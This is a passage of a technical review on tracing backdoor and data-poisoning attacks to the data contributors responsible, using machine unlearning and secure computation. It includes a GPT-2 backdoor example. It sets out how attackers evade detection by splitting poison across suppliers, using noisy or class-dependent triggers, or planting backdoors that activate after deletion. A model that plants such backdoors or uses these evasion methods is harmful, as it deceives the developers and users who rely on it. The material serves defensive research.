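Before training, each contributor publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes its dataset without revealing it. The servers check that the data they receive match the commitments. They sign the list of commitments together with a commitment to the finished model. A client who asks for a prediction gets the answer and a signed receipt for the input, the answer and the model. For an audit, the client, the model's owner and all the contributors enter their inputs again, and the servers compare them with the commitments. If an input doesn't match, the servers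 learn who supplied it. Anyone who tries to sabotage the audit by stopping it exposes at least one dishonest party.

Arc also fixes the random choices made during training, because otherwise someone who controls the order of the examples could use that order to attack the model. An investigator would then look for a culprit among contributors who had done nothing wrong.

The drawback is that every contributor has to be present at the audit with its data, whereas Rose and colleagues expect that some will have left or deleted theirs. Camel's prepared models avoid this problem if the servers do the unlearning while all the contributors are still present. Someone then has to maintain ten secret-shared models for as long as the company uses the original. Lycklama and colleagues designed Arc to avoid storing secret shares for long periods, because the shares need maintenance and have to be split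 again whenever new servers take over.

### A perfect ranking with almost no accusations

A ranking puts someone first even if all ten contributors are honest, so an accusation also needs a threshold. The table shows how unlearning performed when one of the ten contributors was guilty, using the threshold Rose and colleagues set for a 0.1% false accusation rate.

| Data | Attack | Mean average precision | Guilty contributors accused | Honest contributors accused |
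|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 1.00 | 100% | 2.47% |
| Fashion-MNIST | BadNets | 1.00 | 100% | 0.87% |
| SST-2 | BadNets | 1.00 | 3.1% | 0% |
| SST-2 | Style | 1.00 | 85.9% | 0% |
| SST-2 | Syntax | 1.00 | 93.8% | 0% |
| SST-2 | Sentence | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| EMBER | BadNets | 0.99 | 3.1% | 0% |
| EMBER | Explanation-guided | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |

The four attacks on the film reviews in SST-2 differ in their triggers. BadNets inserts a meaningless letter pair such as "qp" at a random position. The style attack rewrites the review in biblical language, the syntax attack gives it a particular grammatical structure, and the sentence attack adds "I watch this 3D movie". On EMBER, BadNets sets randomly selected features of a program to fixed values.

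On SST-2 and EMBER, unlearning ranks the BadNets attacker first in all or nearly all cases, but the attacker's score exceeds the 0.1% threshold only 3.1% of the time, so a company relying on that threshold would almost always miss the attacker. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the same threshold catches every guilty contributor but also flags too many honest ones.

The percentages for guilty contributors on SST-2 and EMBER are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 attack events per attack. If so, 3.1% means two accusations, and the zeros in the last column come from 576 honest scores per attack. Even if those scores were independent, the true rate of false accusations could be as high as 0.5%, so the experiments on these two datasets are too small to confirm that the threshold keeps it down to 0.1%.

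### Why one threshold does not fit all attacks

Part of the gap exists because ranking first among ten contributors is easier than exceeding a threshold that only 0.1% of honest scores exceed. A guilty contributor whose score is higher than 99% of honest scores ranks first about 91% of the time but is still below that threshold.

The larger problem is that attack events start from very different losses than ordinary mistakes. A model is often unsure when it makes an ordinary mistake, whereas a strong backdoor makes it almost certain, with a loss near zero. The following invented losses show how this affects a threshold.

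| | Ordinary mistake | Backdoor in photographs | Backdoor in film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| After unlearning an honest contributor | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.00005 to 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.0003 |
| After unlearning the guilty contributor | – | 3.0 | 0.02 |

In both backdoor cases, the guilty contributor ranks first by a wide margin. If the investigator accuses anyone whose removal at least doubles the loss, no honest contributor comes close to being accused in the ordinary mistake. In the photographs, however, removing an honest contributor can increase the loss fifty-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.005, while the model still gives the attacker's answer a probability of 99.5%.

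If the investigator instead requires the loss to rise by 0.3, they accuse only the guilty contributor in the photographs. But they miss the attacker in the film reviews, because unlearning that attacker's data raises the loss only from 0.0001 to 0.02. This is still a 200-fold increase, whereas unlearning any honest contributor's data at most triples the loss.

Rose and colleagues blame such variation for the false accusations on CIFAR-10. When discussing EMBER, they add that a suitable threshold for unlearning can depend heavily on the attack. They standardise the scores before applying the threshold but don't explain how, and they don't report the losses for SST-2 or EMBER, so it is unclear which of the two problems dominates on those two datasets.

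The number of classes can explain only part of the result. SST-2 and EMBER both have two classes, which lowers the mixture model's limit on the loss to 0.69 and leaves less room above the threshold. But the sentence attack and the explanation-guided attack have the same limit, and the threshold caught both every time.

### Where the threshold comes from

Rose and colleagues could train clean models for the calibration because they had added the poison themselves. A real company doesn't know which of its data are clean, and secure computation prevents it from inspecting them. If it calibrates on the suspect data, some of the mistakes it treats as ordinary may be attacks.

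Calibration also takes a lot of compute. If the threshold is set so that 0.1% of honest scores exceed it, only about one in 1,000 will, so the investigator needs several thousand scores to place it with any confidence. A single clean model can supply 1,000 scores from 100 mistakes, but these all depend on the same training run. To get independent scores, the company has to train more models and do ten unlearning runs on each. The unlearning alone takes 696 hours, so few companies would do this more than once.

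The threshold also depends on honest contributors resembling one another, as they did in these experiments. If one supplier delivers all the photographs taken at night, the investigator has no similar supplier to test to find out how high an honest one might score.

Even a well-calibrated threshold produces many wrongful accusations if attacks are rare. Suppose a company with ten contributors investigates 1,000 errors, of which ten come from a BadNets attack by one contributor and the rest are ordinary mistakes. At a false-accusation rate of 0.1% per contributor, the ordinary mistakes lead to about ten wrongful accusations. The ten errors from the attack lead to ten correct accusations and, at the CIFAR-10 rate of 2.47%, about two more wrongful ones, so more than half of all the accusations would be wrong.

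Rose and colleagues suggest that better tracing of the stealthier attacks may require additional attack events. If the same supplier comes first in five separate investigations, chance is an unlikely explanation. But a supplier that specialises in the attacker's target class could also come first all five times, because its specialisation would raise its score each time.

### False reports

An accusation starts when a client reports an error. Rose and colleagues assume that clients are honest, but warn that a malicious one could submit made-up events to overload the service or incriminate a contributor. They cite Arc's commitments as a remedy. With Arc, a client can request an audit only for a prediction covered by a valid receipt.

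The receipt doesn't prove that the prediction was wrong. A client could photograph a real speed-limit sign, receive the correct answer and report it as an attack. Unlearning the supplier that specialises in speed-limit signs would probably weaken this answer the most. If the photograph is secret-shared too, nobody at the company can look at it to confirm that the model was right.

A client could also use genuine mistakes to harm an honest supplier. If the supplier exceeds the threshold in one out of 1,000 ordinary mistakes, the client would have to audit about 1,000 mistakes on average, which would take seven and a half hours at 27 seconds per query. Limiting the number of audits per client would make this harder, and so would requiring the client to show the input to a trusted examiner before anyone is named.

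### Whether the accused data were in the model

An accused supplier may deny that the company ever trained on its data. The finished model can't settle this, because training on different data can produce the same model, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Training changes the parameters in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. Someone who wants to hide an example can replace its batch with another that moves the parameters in almost the same way. This replacement, called forging, produces a plausible record of a training run that never used the example.

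The unlearning score can't settle the dispute either. Unlearning pictures with a yellow square weakens the backdoor whether or not the model saw those particular pictures during training. So a supplier of poisoned pictures could get a high score even if the company never trained on them.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that an outsider can audit only the procedure a company uses to train or unlearn, not the resulting parameters. Arc's signed commitments provide evidence about that procedure by recording which datasets went into the training, but the supplier itself signs the list.

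### Who poisoned the data

The signature connects the supplier to the dataset, but the supplier may not have known about the poison. It may have bought the photographs from someone else or hired a dishonest labelling firm, or an intruder may have changed the files before delivery. Rose and colleagues use the term "compromised" data owners, which covers suppliers that were attacked. The unlearning score is the same in all these cases because it measures only the data's effect on the model.

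This may not matter to the company at first, since it should stop using the data either way. It matters for a lawsuit or a ban, and for finding the attacker, who may have sold the same photographs to other suppliers. In those cases, someone has to examine the photographs and trace where the supplier got them. Under secure computation, the company has only a name and can't do this without the supplier's cooperation. To clear itself, a supplier could let an outside examiner check its dataset against the commitment made before training and look for yellow squares.

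## When the poison is spread over several contributors

Suppose that only suppliers three and seven delivered pictures of stop signs with yellow squares and the label "speed limit". The company retrains its model without supplier three's data, but supplier seven's pictures still create the backdoor, and the new model makes the same mistake. Leaving out supplier seven instead gives the same result. The decision rule used by Shan and colleagues clears any group whose removal does not raise the loss on the attack event, so it wrongly clears both suppliers.

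An attacker can spread the poison across two suppliers by breaking into both or by selling both the same altered photographs. Rose and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, even perfect unlearning cannot expose either supplier.

### Why removing one of two copies changes nothing

For a model with parameters *θ*, let *L*c(*θ*) be the average loss on clean data and *L*p(*θ*) the average loss on poisoned data, each measured against the labels in the data. A low *L*p(*θ*) means the model gives the attacker's answers. *M*c and *M*p are the lowest values these losses can reach with any parameters.

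The theorem assumes that at least one model reaches both *M*c and *M*p. Then, for any clean share α strictly between 0 and 1, the models with the lowest loss on the mixed data are exactly those that reach both minima. The proof has four steps:

1. The loss on the mixed data is α*L*c(*θ*) + (1 − α)*L*p(*θ*).
2. Neither part can fall below its minimum, so no model has a loss below α*M*c + (1 − α)*M*p.
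3. By assumption, some model reaches both minima. Its loss equals this bound, so the bound is the lowest loss possible.
4. Take any other model with this lowest loss. If its loss on clean data were above *M*c, its loss on poisoned data would have to be below *M*p to make up for it, which is impossible. The same argument works the other way round, so this model reaches both minima too.

The clean share α affects how low the loss can go, but the same models reach the lowest loss whatever its value.

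To apply this to ten suppliers, suppose that two hold copies of the same poisoned dataset and the other eight hold copies of a clean dataset of equal size.

| Training data | Clean copies | Poisoned copies | Clean share | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten suppliers | 8 | 2 | 80% | fit clean and poisoned data |
| Without one honest supplier | 7 | 2 | 77.8% | the same |
| Without one guilty supplier | 8 | 1 | 88.9% | the same |
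| Without both guilty suppliers | 8 | 0 | 100% | fit clean data |

An investigator who retrains the model without one supplier at a time therefore has no reason to expect the loss on the attack event to depend on whether the omitted supplier is guilty or honest.

If only one supplier holds the poison, leaving out that supplier's data raises the clean share to 100%, a case the theorem does not cover. The loss on poisoned data then has zero weight, so step 4 fails and some of the best models lack the backdoor. The theorem does not determine which of these models training will produce, but without yellow squares in the training data, nothing trains the network to link them to speed limits.

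The assumption that one model can fit both kinds of data is plausible for backdoors. Clean pictures contain no yellow squares, so a flexible network can classify ordinary stop signs correctly and still give the attacker's answer when a square is present. The assumption fails if the poison contradicts the clean data. Suppose the training set contains 100 correctly labelled pictures of rusty stop signs, and two suppliers each add 75 similar ones labelled "speed limit". If the model can't tell the two kinds apart, its best estimate of the probability of "speed limit" is 150 in 250, or 60%. Removing either supplier and retraining lowers this to 75 in 175, or 43%, so the model gives the right answer. Retraining would therefore expose both suppliers, even though each contributed only half the poison.

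### Retraining when some of the poison remains

The theorem describes models with the lowest possible loss, whereas real training stops at a model whose loss is low but not the lowest possible. A network may also fail to learn a backdoor from too few examples. If an attack needs 500 poisoned pictures and two suppliers deliver 250 each, removing either supplier's pictures and retraining breaks the attack, which exposes both suppliers.

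Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested whether developers can repair a poisoned model when they have found only part of the manipulated data. The researchers added a few white pixels to 1% of the training pictures and gave those pictures the same wrong label. Retraining without 80% of them did not remove the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 pictures, so the remaining 100 were enough to preserve it. If five suppliers had delivered 100 each, the developer could have dropped the pictures from any four, retrained and still had a backdoored model.

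Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup extended these tests in *Potion* (2024), using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They poisoned 100, 500 or 1,000 pictures and varied how many the developer finds. They measured repair as the share of triggered test pictures that the new model classifies correctly, relative to a model retrained without any poison.

| Poison found and removed before retraining | Triggered pictures classified correctly |
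|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.2% |
| One picture | 19.5% |
| 10% to 90%, on average | about 34% |
| All | 99.99% |

The third figure follows from the reported average of 40.7% for shares from 10% to 100%. The original model gets some triggered pictures right partly because about a tenth of those in CIFAR-10 already belong to the attacker's target class.

The backdoor usually returns after retraining if some of the poison remains, as the theorem predicts. But the improvement from 18% to 34% suggests that some attacks weaken when enough of their poison is gone. Tran, Li and Madry also found almost no backdoor after removing most of the poison and retraining. So an attacker who wants to defeat exact retraining has to give each compromised supplier enough poison to create the backdoor on its own.

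### Why approximate unlearning can detect shared poison

Approximate unlearning keeps supplier three's yellow squares in the training data but gives them a no-knowledge label, which counteracts supplier seven's copies. Rose and colleagues conclude that approximate unlearning is more resilient to shared poison than exact retraining.

In an example with ten classes, the model initially gives the backdoor's target class a probability of 99.9%, which is a loss of 0.001. By the mixture formula, unlearning one guilty supplier's data raises that loss to 2.30 if the supplier holds all the poison, to 0.60 if two suppliers share it equally, and to 0.26 if four do.

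Unlearning an honest supplier leaves the loss at 0.001, so all four guilty suppliers should still rank above the honest ones. Under the same model, exact removal of one of several guilty suppliers also leaves the loss at 0.001.

Splitting the poison among several suppliers hides an attack better when the model's prediction of the attacker's output is less confident. If that output's probability starts at 50%, the loss with four guilty suppliers rises only from 0.69 to 0.92.

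For tracing, then, an unlearning method that imitates retraining more closely, as privacy research wants, could be a worse detector.

The rest of the fine-tuning also counteracts the relabelled pictures, because it keeps training the model on the other suppliers' poison with the attacker's label. Schoepf and colleagues say this kind of training is why privacy-oriented methods fail to repair backdoored models. One such method, SCRUB, alternates between unlearning the poison already found and training on the remaining data, which teaches the model the backdoor again. This matters less for tracing, which only compares suppliers.

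Rose and colleagues did not run exact retraining as a detector, so none of their experiments measures the difference directly. Their BadNets test on CIFAR-10 comes closest. With four guilty contributors, each held about 625 of the 2,500 poisoned pictures. Results from Goel and colleagues suggest that after retraining without one contributor's pictures, the other 1,875 would easily preserve the backdoor. Approximate unlearning still ranked all four above the six honest contributors every time.

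### From one to four guilty contributors

The other attacks were harder to trace. In each test, Rose and colleagues kept the total amount of poison the same and divided it randomly among the guilty contributors. The table shows how many of these contributors exceeded the 0.1% threshold and how average precision changed.

| Data and attack | One guilty | Two | Three | Four | Average precision, one → four |
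|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, subpopulation | 92.1% | 54.8% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 1.00 → 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10, Sleeper Agent | 79.4% | 47.2% | 23.1% | 9.4% | 0.996 → 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 25.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 0% | 0.91 → 0.84 |
| SST-2, style | 85.9% | 50.0% | 25.5% | 4.7% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| SST-2, syntax | 93.8% | 69.5% | 21.4% | 0% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
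| SST-2, sentence | 100% | 26.6% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| EMBER, BadNets | 3.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.99 → 0.78 |
| EMBER, explanation-guided | 100% | 97.7% | 98.4% | 5.9% | 1.00 → 1.00 |

In the subpopulation attack, the four guilty contributors stay near the top of the ranking, but their scores no longer reach the threshold, so a company that relies on the threshold would miss almost all of them. It would find them by accusing the first four contributors in the ranking, but it doesn't know how many to accuse.

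Average precision also makes the decline look smaller than it is, because a random ranking scores higher when more contributors are guilty. With ten contributors, a random ranking averages 0.29 if one is guilty and 0.53 if four are. The score of 0.78 for BadNets on EMBER is therefore only about halfway between a random ranking and a perfect one.

The threshold can fail suddenly. In the explanation-guided malware attack, tracing caught 98% of the guilty contributors when there were three and 6% when there were four. The mixture model doesn't predict such a sharp drop. With two classes and a confident backdoor, it predicts that unlearning a third of the poison raises the loss to 0.18 and unlearning a quarter raises it to 0.13. A threshold between those two values could still cause the collapse if the scores vary little from one attack event to the next, but Rose and colleagues do not report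 the scores, so this is a guess.

Standardising the scores before applying the threshold may also hide guilty contributors. If an investigator measures how many standard deviations each score lies above the average of the ten, one guilty contributor above nine honest ones with equal scores gets a 3. Four guilty contributors with equal scores above six such honest ones get only 1.2 each, because their high scores raise both the average and the spread. Rose and colleagues can't have used this formula with a strict threshold, since they caught all four BadNets contributors, but another form of standardisation could have a similar, milder effect.

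The test with twenty contributors helps separate the two explanations. For the subpopulation attack, the threshold caught 40% of the guilty contributors when there were two, 8% when there were four, 0.8% when there were six and none when there were eight. Two in twenty is the same proportion as one in ten, so standardisation should have a similar effect. The true-positive rate still fell from 92% with one in ten to 40% with two in twenty, which suggests that dividing the poison caused the drop.

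However, the true-positive rate also fell for the gradient-similarity score, which does not depend on whether other contributors hold copies. On the same attack, it identified 72% of the guilty contributors when one in ten was guilty and 24% when four in ten were. With twenty contributors, it identified 96% when two were guilty and 60% when eight were. Something besides the shared copies must lower these rates, possibly standardisation.

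With twenty contributors, BadNets remained easy to trace by unlearning, even when eight of them were guilty. On the subpopulation attack, average precision fell to 0.95 with four guilty contributors and 0.90 with eight. The 0.90 figure for eight comes from the paper's table, though the paper's text gives it for four.

### Removing several contributors at once

If the company leaves out suppliers three and seven together, no poison remains and exact retraining works again. But the company doesn't know which pair to test. Ten suppliers form 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 210 groups of four. Including the ten single suppliers, the company needs 385 tests to cover every case with up to four guilty suppliers. For twenty suppliers with up to eight guilty, it needs 263,949 tests.

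Approximate unlearning reduces the computation each test needs, but not the number of tests. Ten unlearning runs on CIFAR-10 take 696 hours under the semi-honest protocol. At that rate, 385 tests would take about three years on one set of servers.

Even if removing a group of suppliers breaks the attack, some of its members may be honest. Removing suppliers three and seven breaks the attack, but so does removing them together with supplier one, who is honest. The investigator therefore has to look for the smallest group whose removal breaks the attack, which means testing its subgroups too.

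If the investigator can read the training data, the repeated clustering used by Shan and colleagues avoids most of this work. It groups pictures regardless of who supplied them, so the investigator can unlearn both suppliers' copies together.

Removing one supplier at a time would take less computation. The company unlearns each supplier separately, drops the one with the highest score, retrains without it and checks the attack event again. If the error persists, it repeats this with the remaining suppliers. With four guilty suppliers among ten, this takes 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 = 34 unlearning runs and four retrainings, if the highest score always belongs to a guilty supplier. The search should also get easier with each round, because each guilty supplier still in the data holds a larger share of the remaining poison. In the ten-class example, the loss after unlearning a guilty supplier would rise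 from 0.26 in the first round to 0.36, 0.60 and finally 2.30.

Rose and colleagues did not test such a search, but their rankings suggest which attacks it would work against. With four guilty contributors, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.992 for the subpopulation attack, so the top-ranked contributor was guilty in at least 98% of cases. For Witches' Brew it was 0.903, which guarantees only 81%. If the company dropped an honest contributor, it would be hard to notice, because the error would also persist after dropping one of several guilty ones.

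A company that has identified some poisoned pictures may be able to repair its model without finding the rest. Selective Synaptic Dampening, one of the methods that Goel and colleagues tested, shrinks the parameters that matter much more for the known poison than for the training data as a whole. It involves no further training, so the model cannot relearn the backdoor from the undiscovered poison. In their tests, it removed a BadNets backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified, but the model's overall accuracy fell considerably.

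Schoepf and colleagues developed a version called XLF that is less sensitive to errors in estimating which parameters matter. Across their CIFAR tests, the model classified 94% of triggered pictures correctly after XLF, compared with 83% after the original method and 41% after retraining. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.4 percentage points with XLF and by 5.7 with the original method. When only one poisoned picture was known, XLF still repaired 68%, but no method could remove a trigger that moves between corners.

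*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) states that existing methods degrade rapidly when the developer has found less than 80% of the harmful data. This is true of retraining and the methods that imitate it, but not always of dampening when the trigger is simple. If suppliers three and seven used the same yellow square, dampening with pictures from supplier three alone might repair the model. The company would still not know about supplier seven, which could poison the next delivery.

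## Attacks that leave a weak or misleading signal

A supplier can also escape the unlearning test without help from another. The test works when the loss on the attack event rises clearly more after the model unlearns the guilty supplier's data than after it unlearns an honest supplier's. An attacker can therefore try to keep the rise small for the guilty supplier, or to make the loss rise for honest suppliers too.

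### Clean-label attacks

The table shows how often Rose and colleagues caught the one guilty contributor among ten with their 0.1% threshold. The third column gives the share of that contributor's data that was poisoned.

| Data and attack | Labels | Poisoned share | Average precision | Guilty contributors accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | dirty | 50% | 1.00 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, subpopulation | dirty | 20% | 1.00 | 92% |
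| CIFAR-10, Sleeper Agent | clean | 10% | 0.996 | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | clean | 10% | 0.913 | 25% |
| EMBER, explanation-guided | clean | 10% | 1.00 | 100% |
| EMBER, BadNets | dirty | 10% | 0.99 | 3% |

On CIFAR-10, the threshold catches fewer contributors as the poisoned share of their data falls. Dilution can't be the only cause, though, because Sleeper Agent and Witches' Brew have the same poisoned share and very different results. Clean labels don't explain the misses either, since on EMBER the threshold caught the clean-label attack every time and almost always missed the dirty-label one.

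Witches' Brew, unlike Sleeper Agent, has no trigger. Its attack event is an ordinary picture, so the model's answer also depends on clean pictures of the true class and of the attacker's target class, and every contributor holds both kinds. In the first-order calculation for the start of unlearning, a poisoned picture and a clean picture of the target class differ only in how much their features overlap with those of the attack event. Sleeper Agent could also change each pixel twice as much as Witches' Brew, and Shan and colleagues found that larger changes made Bullseye Polytope poison easier to trace.

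A contributor can rank first and still stay below the threshold, as a rough calculation shows. Rose and colleagues drew each contributor's mix of classes at random, and with their settings a contributor has an average of about 500 pictures of a given class, with a standard deviation of about 150. Suppose that the feature overlap is 0.5 for a poisoned picture and 0.3 for a clean picture of the target class (both values are invented). If the guilty contributor's 500 pictures of that class are all poisoned, they raise its score by 500 × 0.2 = 100 compared with clean ones. Honest scores have a standard deviation of 150 × 0.3 = 45, so the guilty contributor is 2.2 standard deviations above the honest average. If honest scores follow a normal distribution, it outranks all nine honest contributors almost 90% of the time. But a threshold that only 0.1% of honest scores exceed is 3.1 standard deviations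 above the average. With 2,500 backdoored pictures and an overlap of 1, BadNets would be more than 50 standard deviations above the average.

Rose and colleagues also blame the varying success of clean-label attacks. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) used the same technique as Witches' Brew and fooled their classifier on only about 30% of their target pictures. An attack that fails this often probably succeeds only narrowly on some of the targets it does fool, so unlearning can't lower the classifier's confidence in the wrong label by much.

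The 25% figure is uncertain. The percentages for Witches' Brew are consistent with a test of only 24 attack events, of which the threshold caught six. If the test was that small, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 47%.

### Why a search for single pictures does better

Shan and colleagues found 96.8% of the poisoned pictures in a Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, also with 1% of the training data poisoned. The 25% is consistent with this result because it is a share of contributors and depends on a strict threshold. Without the threshold, the gap is smaller. If there were 24 attack events, an average precision of 0.913 means the guilty contributor ranked first in 21 of them, or 87.5%.

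The search also tests groups with a much higher share of poisoned pictures. When the investigator unlearns all of a contributor's pictures, nine of every ten relabelled pictures are clean. The search discards clean pictures each round until 99.7% of those remaining are poisoned. With 500 poisoned pictures in the training set, it flags about 485 pictures, of which one or two are clean. If the company knows who supplied each picture, it can trace nearly all the flagged pictures to the same contributor.

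The attacks may also have differed in strength. Rose and colleagues took their poisoned pictures from a benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, and ready-made poison may work less reliably on a new model. Running the search on the same poisoned pictures and counting the flagged ones per contributor would show how much of the gap comes from dilution.

The search has to read the training data, which secure computation rules out. A company could instead reduce the dilution by unlearning only each contributor's pictures with the label the model wrongly gave. The poison in a clean-label attack always has that label, so the guilty contributor's group would shrink from 5,000 pictures to perhaps 500 or 1,000 without losing any of the poison. Rose and colleagues did not test this. It would not help with honest contributors who specialise in that class, and the company could no longer prepare just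 one altered model per contributor before an attack.

### Backdoors with uncertain answers

The mixture model predicts a weak signal when the attacker's answer is not much more probable than the others. Rose and colleagues tested this using a version of BadNets with noisy labels on the backdoored pictures. Average precision on CIFAR-10 fell from 1.00 to 0.65, and the threshold caught 22% of the guilty contributors instead of all.

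If the noisy backdoor gives the attacker's answer a probability of 15%, unlearning all the poison raises the loss only from 1.90 to 2.30, so minor disturbances matter. If unlearning an honest contributor happens to lower the probability from 15% to 12%, the loss rises about half as much as it does for the guilty contributor.

This weakness arises because the no-knowledge label closely resembles the noisy labels it replaces. Retraining does not use this label, so a company that can afford ten retraining runs could still find the poison if it all came from one contributor.

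The company can also make the attack less useful by not letting the model act on low-probability answers. For example, a car could slow down rather than drive through the junction when its classifier's answer has only a 15% probability. The attacker would then need a backdoor that gives the wrong answer a higher probability, which is easier to trace.

### Backdoors that depend on the model's ordinary accuracy

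Rose and colleagues also tested a backdoor whose wrong answer depends on the true class, so a stop sign gets one wrong label and a yield sign gets another. The network has to recognise what is in the picture before it can give the attacker's answer. Unlearning an honest contributor's data makes the network slightly worse at this, which disrupts the attack and raises the loss on the attack event.

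The mixture model does not predict this effect because it ignores the features that clean and triggered pictures share in a network. The effect also removes an advantage investigators had with ordinary backdoors. Xie and colleagues found that backdoors could survive fine-tuning that badly damaged a model's ordinary accuracy, but a backdoor that depends on this accuracy should weaken along with it.

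The table shows the results for each change alone and for both together, again with one guilty contributor among ten.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, average precision | CIFAR-10, accused | Fashion-MNIST, average precision | Fashion-MNIST, accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noisy labels | 0.65 | 22% | 0.99 | 7% |
| Class-dependent | 0.97 | 79% | 1.00 | 95% |
| Both | 0.32 | 0.6% | 0.99 | 19% |

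On CIFAR-10, class dependence alone lowers average precision by 0.03, and noisy labels alone lower it by 0.35. Together they lower it by 0.68, far more than the sum of their separate effects. This fits the theory, because class dependence adds variation to the honest contributors' scores. That variation matters little when the guilty contributor's loss rises sharply, but it can completely hide a small rise.

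An average precision of 0.32 is barely better than the 0.29 of a random ranking. The guilty contributor ranked first in at most 24% of cases, so a company that always accused the top name would accuse an honest contributor at least three times out of four. The threshold protects honest contributors much better. With it, the company would accuse only 0.02% of them in the combined attack, compared with 2.47% for plain BadNets.

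The ranking hardly suffers on Fashion-MNIST, but the threshold still misses most of the noisy backdoors. This pattern would appear if the guilty contributor's loss rose only a little while the honest contributors' losses barely moved. The settings may also play a part. The learning rate for unlearning was a tenth of the starting rate for training on Fashion-MNIST and a hundredth on CIFAR-10, so unlearning may have gone further on Fashion-MNIST. Neither explanation shows why the threshold caught more of the combined attacks (19%) than of those with noisy labels alone (7%).

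### When unlearning fails to remove the poison

Even if the investigator unlearns exactly the right data, the model may keep its wrong answer. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods, using the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. None matched retraining across the attacks.

The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 with 750 poisoned pictures. The last column covers an attack on the model's overall accuracy, which fell to 81.7%. Retraining without the poison restored it to 89.2%.

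| Unlearning method | Effect on Witches' Brew | Accuracy after unlearning the general attack |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training on the other data | little or none | 87.7% |
| The same, with random noise in each update | poison remains | 10% |
| Continue training only the last layers | little or none | 71.2% |
| Retrain only the last layers | little or none | 49.9% |
| SCRUB | none | 85.5% |
| Raise the loss on the poison | partial, but accuracy falls by well over 10% | 10% |
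| NegGrad+ (raise the loss on the poison, train on the rest) | poison remains | 10% |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | poison remains | – |

An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing among ten classes. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' own results, SCRUB partly reverses the general attack, although they write that it fails completely. With 1,250 poisoned pictures, SCRUB raised accuracy from 69.6% to 84.2%, closing about three-quarters of the gap to the retrained model's accuracy.

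The methods did no better on text. Pawelczyk and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using film reviews that contained the word "Disney". None of the methods they tried removed it. Raising the loss on the poison had partly worked on pictures but brought no similar improvement on text. Selective Synaptic Dampening had removed simple BadNets triggers in tests by Goel and colleagues. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute its failure in their own tests to their more adversarial attacks.

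They offer two explanations for the failures and tested both on simple linear models. First, poison moves the parameters further than the same amount of clean data, so unlearning it takes more updates than the budget allows. In one experiment, they needed 3,200 clean examples to move the parameters as far as 1,000 poisoned ones did. Second, poison moves the parameters in a direction almost perpendicular to the updates from clean data, so further training on clean data can't reverse the movement, and a method has to use the poisoned examples themselves.

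Shan and colleagues' no-knowledge method was not among the eight methods tested. It uses the suspect examples, as does raising the loss on the poison, the only method that had some success against Witches' Brew. NegGrad+ uses them too, but Pawelczyk and colleagues gave the poison only 0.1% of the total weight, whereas the no-knowledge objective gives a supplier with a tenth of the data 10% of the weight. This is a reason to expect more from the no-knowledge label, though only an experiment on the same attacks could confirm it.

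Unlearning that fails to repair the model can still be enough for tracing, which only compares the losses for different suppliers. Tracing fails when unlearning the poison does not change the loss. Shan and colleagues' rule then clears the group that contains the poison, and the result does not show that the unlearning failed.

A company could test for this problem before any attack. It would put a harmless backdoor into one supplier's data, train a test model and check whether unlearning exposes that supplier. Rose and colleagues calibrate on clean models, which measures only false accusations. If unlearning passes the test with one kind of poison, that is weak evidence that it would work on another. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, also assumes that the company has already identified the poison, and finds that success varies considerably with the type of attack and its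 setting. One of the methods it compared kept the model accurate after unlearning 2,500 mislabelled pictures but not after unlearning 5,000.

An attacker can also deliberately make unlearning fail. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld attacked certified unlearning methods, which track their own error and retrain the model when that error becomes too large. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that their poison increases this error, so the company has to retrain more often and loses much of the time unlearning was meant to save. Shan and colleagues gave up the guarantees of certified methods to make their own method faster. If similar poison worked against the no-knowledge method, the company would get an inaccurate score instead of a signal to retrain.

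### Attacks that wait for a deletion

Some attacks use unlearning to activate a backdoor. Companies unlearn data for ordinary reasons, such as deletion requests under privacy law, which an attacker who supplied data can also make. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) presents a backdoor that is weak after training and becomes effective once the company unlearns certain clean data. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), the attacker supplies extra examples that keep the backdoor dormant until the company unlearns those examples.

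An investigator tracing an error asks the counterfactual question of which data still in the model caused it, but in these attacks part of the cause is that other data were deleted. Unlearning the remaining groups may still expose the poison that carries the backdoor. But someone who notices that the errors began after a deletion and examines the deleted data may find only harmless pictures.

The no-knowledge label can also mislead an investigator who tests a group of examples that suppresses a backdoor. Retraining without that group would strengthen the attack, so the loss on the attack event would fall. But if the examples resemble the attack event, relabelling them teaches the model to be unsure about similar inputs, which could weaken the attack and raise the loss. The test would then flag the examples that were suppressing the backdoor. Neither Shan and colleagues nor Rose and colleagues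 included such an attack in their experiments.

Repairing a model carries a similar risk. A company that drops an accused supplier and makes its model unlearn the supplier's data may activate a second backdoor that the data had suppressed, so it should test the repaired model as carefully as a new one.

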